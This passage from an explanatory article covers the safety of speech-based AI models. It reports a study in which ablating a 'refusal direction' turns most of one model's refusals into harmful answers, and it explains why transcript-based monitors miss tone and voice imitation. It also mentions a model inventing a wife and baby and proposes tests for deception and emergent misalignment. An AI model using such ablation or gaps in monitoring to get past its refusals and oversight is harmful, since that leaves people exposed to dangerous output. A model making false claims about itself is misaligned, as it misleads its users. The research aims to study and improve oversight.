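These gaps are much larger than those for openly harmful requests. Poor recordings can't explain them, because people identified the same signs in 91% to 99% of the clips they checked. Synthetic voices don't seem to explain them either. When the researchers repeated four of their tests with recordings of real people, the models' average scores rose by two or three points on three tests and fell by about three points on the privacy test.

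When asked directly, the best models could usually tell whether the speaker was a child or an adult, but they didn't use this information when answering an ordinary question. In 2024, SALMon had found something similar in Spirit LM Expressive, which could often tell that a speaker's emotion had changed but not whether the emotion suited the words.

The exact scores depend on what Wang and colleagues consider a good answer. Many adults would be annoyed if an assistant commented on their mood before explaining how to use a kitchen knife. GPT-4o-Audio's results with children are harder to defend, since the model gave a direct answer every time.

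### Where safe behaviour comes from

These models all learned from text, and much of their safe behaviour seems to come from it. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, looked for the part of five speech-text models that makes them refuse requests. They played the models 588 harmful requests and 588 harmless ones on related subjects, then used the average difference between the two groups' internal vectors to define a direction. Removing this direction from the vectors shows how much a model's refusals depend on it.

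They measured the result by comparing the probabilities of typical first words:

G = ln [P(opening such as "I'm" or "Sorry") / P(opening such as "Sure" or "Here")]

In Qwen2.5-Omni, G averaged 6.85 for harmful requests, so a refusal was typically about 940 times as likely as a compliant answer. Removing the direction in the middle of the language model reduced G to −0.25, which made refusal and compliance nearly equally likely. Removing the corresponding direction where the audio enters the language model changed G by only 0.013. A direction calculated only from written requests worked 99% as well on spoken ones.

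This is good evidence that Qwen2.5-Omni's tendency to refuse depends mostly on what it inherited from its text model. The size of the effect is less certain because the harmful requests were worded as commands and the harmless ones came from templates. With more natural harmless requests, removing the direction lowered G by 1.79 instead of 7.10.

A speech-only model has no text model to inherit refusals from. Without further training, it will respond to a dangerous request as people in its recordings tended to respond. Its developers would have to use speech to train it to refuse, and couldn't rely on earlier text tests to show that the training had worked.

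### Testing a model that can't read

Speech-only models can't take written tests, and they don't write out their reasoning. Researchers can check the intermediate steps that a text LLM often writes before answering, although those steps may be incomplete or misleading. Moshi produces a running text of its own words, but GSLM2 and Dessa produce only sound.

Researchers can read a text safety test aloud to a speech model and transcribe its spoken answers. If the speech recogniser gets the words right, the transcript shows whether the model gave dangerous instructions. It doesn't show whether the model laughed at someone in distress, said "I'm sure you'll be fine" sarcastically, or switched to the user's voice. OpenAI's 2024 safeguards for GPT-4o also depended heavily on transcripts. The company ran its existing text filter on what the user and the model had said, and needed a separate voice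 classifier because the filter couldn't detect voice imitation.

Live conversation makes monitoring harder because the user may hear a sentence before a recogniser has finished transcribing it. GPT-Live's safeguards check speech during the conversation and can interrupt it. This can limit the harm, but the model may already have spoken some of the words.

Paired tests don't need a transcript. Higuchi and colleagues used them to test GSLM2's vocabulary, grammar and sense of a story, and researchers could adapt them for safety. For example, they could record a speaker describing chest pain, followed by two alternative replies in the same voice, one urging the speaker to call an ambulance and the other suggesting they sleep it off. A model should give the first reply a higher probability. But passing wouldn't show how often the model produces one of the countless other bad replies. GSLM2 poses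 another problem because its published paired scores come from different outputs than those that determine which sounds it produces when it speaks.

Human listeners can notice tone, laughter and bad timing, but they make mistakes. The people who checked Wang and colleagues' recordings found emotion harder to identify than the other signs. A warm voice might also make bad advice sound better than it is. Rare failures are a bigger problem. Researchers need about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of hearing at least one example of a failure that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999). At five minutes each, that is 250 hours of listening.

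Probes are another option because they work on a model's internal vectors, whether it learned from speech or text. A simple probe is a small classifier trained on those vectors to detect, for example, whether the speaker is in distress. Foo and Lee show that probes aren't enough, because they can detect information that has little effect on the model's behavior. In an early layer of Qwen2.5-Omni, harmful and harmless requests were almost perfectly distinguishable, but removing that difference changed G by only 0.10, so the model's refusals barely depended on the difference in that layer.

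Changing the vectors is a stronger test than reading them, but it still may not predict what a model says. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers but none of DeSTA2.5-Audio's, though it changed G by a similar amount in both. Testing a speech-only model this way would also require a new measure, because the model's first output is a fragment of sound rather than a word like "Sorry". Researchers could start with GSLM2, whose weights Higuchi and colleagues have published.

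### Sounding human and hearing emotion

Some risks depend more on how human a voice model sounds than on what it says. Croucher calls the old robotic voice a safety feature and argues that models like Dessa also undermine the FBI's advice to listen for odd tone and word choice. The FBI also suggests that families agree on a secret word, which doesn't depend on how good the imitation is. The impostor who copied Marco Rubio's voice in 2025 contacted three foreign ministers but left only voicemails, and Croucher expects the next impostor to hold a conversation.

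*AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (Schneier on Security, 2025) proposes that companies make AI voices sound artificial by using a ring modulator, which combines a voice with a steady low tone and was often used for robots in films and television. The words remain clear, and the effect is simple enough to add during a live call. This would help people avoid mistaking an ordinary assistant for a person, which matters for a model like Dessa that has described a job and family of its own. It wouldn't stop scammers, who could leave the effect out.

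In its announcement of Dessa, Block argues nearly the opposite, saying that AI is still almost deaf to the emotion in people's voices and that this becomes more dangerous as AI gains power and independence. Wang and colleagues' results support part of this, since current assistants often fail to change their answer when the speaker's voice calls for it. But the better models could identify many of those vocal signs when asked, so recognizing the signs is not enough to make a model act on them. Block has published no test of whether Dessa does so more reliably.

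The two arguments are compatible, since a model could listen for distress and still answer in an obviously artificial voice. Block's argument doesn't justify making the voice as human as possible, although people may open up more to a voice that sounds human.

A human-sounding voice could also encourage emotional reliance. During early testing of GPT-4o, OpenAI noticed people using the language of personal relationships, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI's newer scores for emotional reliance measure whether the model responds appropriately, not whether people become dependent on it, which would require following users for weeks or months.

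OpenAI tested persuasion directly in a study of political opinions with more than 3,800 people in the US. Recordings of GPT-4o's voice changed opinions 78% as much as recordings of a person did, and live conversations with it changed them 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the effects of GPT-4o's recordings and conversations were both close to zero. These results are mildly reassuring about a single conversation with a 2024 model, but they are weak evidence about the effects of a more natural voice that someone talks to every day.

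### The tests nobody has published

When Block released Dessa, team lead Ragavan Thurairatnam invited outside safety researchers to look for risks the company hadn't anticipated. None appears to have published findings by early December 2026. Block hasn't said whether the researchers can examine the model's weights or only talk to it. Probes require the weights, which Block could provide fairly easily because Dessa runs on a laptop.

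There also appears to be no published test of deception in any speech-only model. A false statement, such as Dessa's account of a wife and baby, doesn't show deception without evidence that the model has the correct information and withholds it for a reason.

Researchers could have one person tell Dessa about a surprise party on Friday and ask it to keep the party secret, then have the guest of honour ask what is happening on Friday. In other conversations, they would leave out the request for secrecy. If Dessa hid the party only when asked to, it would be adjusting what it revealed, though perhaps only by imitating how people keep secrets. If it failed to mention the party in both cases, it might have lost track of what it was told.

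Researchers also don't seem to have tested speech-only models for emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour then behaves badly in unrelated situations. They have seen this in text models. They could train one copy of a speech-only model on recordings of mechanics giving dangerous advice about cars, and another on the same voices giving good advice. Listeners who didn't know which copy they were hearing would then judge conversations about other subjects. The second copy is essential because a speech-only model without safety training may already say harmful things, and any further training could change how it talks.
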